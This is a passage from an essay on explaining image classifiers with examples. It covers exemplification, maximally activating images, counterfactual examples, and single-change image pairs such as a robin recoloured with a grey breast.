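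The answer about teaching is right, and it also justifies the father in using what he knows about birds to choose a good robin for his daughter. The answer about research is incomplete. A program can find the image that most excites a unit without using the category "robin", so the choice of image is weakly independent of that category. But the image has countless properties, and the researcher has to decide which of them excited the unit. If she picks the ones that seem to her typical of robins, she is attributing her own category to the model. She can avoid this only by testing the properties, for example by changing the colour and leaving everything else alone.

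The theory of exemplification therefore explains what an example has to do, but not how to find the property it should exemplify. In a tailor's shop, custom settles this, because tailors and most of their customers know that a swatch is a sample of cloth and not of size. No such custom exists for image classifiers. People bring the habits they have formed with one another, and assume that a picture of a robin is meant to show the robin. Mann's proposal also needs a test with users, since her argument is philosophical and she reports no experiment on whether her exemplars help people more than ordinary examples do.

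A contrast could supply part of what custom doesn't. Poché and colleagues describe one kind, the counterfactual example. For real photographs, this is the training photograph closest to the new one among those for which the model gives a different output. A viewer shown a robin and the closest photograph that the model does not classify as a robin can look for the difference between them. But the software needs a measure of distance to find that photograph, so feature weights must again be chosen. Two real photographs also usually differ in many ways at once, from the bird's posture to the weather.

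A pair of photographs that differ by one deliberate change avoids both problems. Suppose the software displays the robin twice, once unaltered and once with a grey breast, with the outputs "robin" and "sparrow". Because nothing else differs between the pictures, the viewer can see which property is meant, and the change in output is evidence that the model relies on it. She could then predict the output for another recoloured robin and check whether she is right. This method doesn't require measuring how similar the two pictures are, but someone has to think of recolouring the breast. If the model also relies on a watermark in the corner, this pair won't reveal it.
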